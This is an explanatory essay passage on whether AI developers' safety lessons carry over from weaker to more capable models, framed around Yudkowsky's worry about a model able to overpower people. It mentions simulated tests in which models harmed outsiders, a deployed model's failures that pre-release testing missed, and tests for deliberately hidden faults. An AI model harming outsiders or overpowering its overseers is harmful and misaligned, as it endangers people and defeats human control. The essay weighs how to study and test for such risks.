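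Current models offer only indirect evidence about how far lessons carry over. In Anthropic's simulated tests, newer models harmed outsiders less often than Mythos 5 did, which suggests some lessons carried over between models. But OpenAI's employees ran into failures in its long-running model that pre-release tests had missed. Neither case shows whether lessons would carry over in the step Yudkowsky worries about most, from a model that can't overpower people to one that can.

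### What each side would have to show

People who expect earlier errors to teach developers enough could test this fairly directly. Before training a new model, a developer could write down which faults it expects and which methods should prevent them. It could then apply those methods unchanged and let outside testers look for faults it had not predicted. If the methods kept working across large gains in capability, without repairs after each release, that would be evidence that lessons carry over. Developers would also have to show that their tests can find faults other researchers have deliberately hidden in a model, and that they would pause development for as long as a repair took.

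Such a record would build up slowly. If a method worked on five generations of models in a row, and each generation were an equally hard and independent trial, the method's chance of failing on the next could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Ten successes would lower that limit to 26 per cent. Researchers would have to lower it further by understanding why the method works, much as engineers rely on what they know about metal as well as on how many bridges have stayed up.

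Yudkowsky's side also has to support its claim that failure is very likely. The fact that a fatal error allows no retry is not enough, since this is also true of drinking from a bottle of water, which is rarely dangerous. They need evidence that important faults will stay hidden in weaker systems even when researchers try hard to provoke them, or that repairs tend to break as models become more capable. They could name such faults in advance and check whether they appear in later models that are still too weak to do irreparable harm. Their case would be weaker if most faults in the later models had already appeared in earlier ones and the old repairs still worked. If new faults kept appearing after each gain in capability, developers would have good reason to expect more after the next gain.
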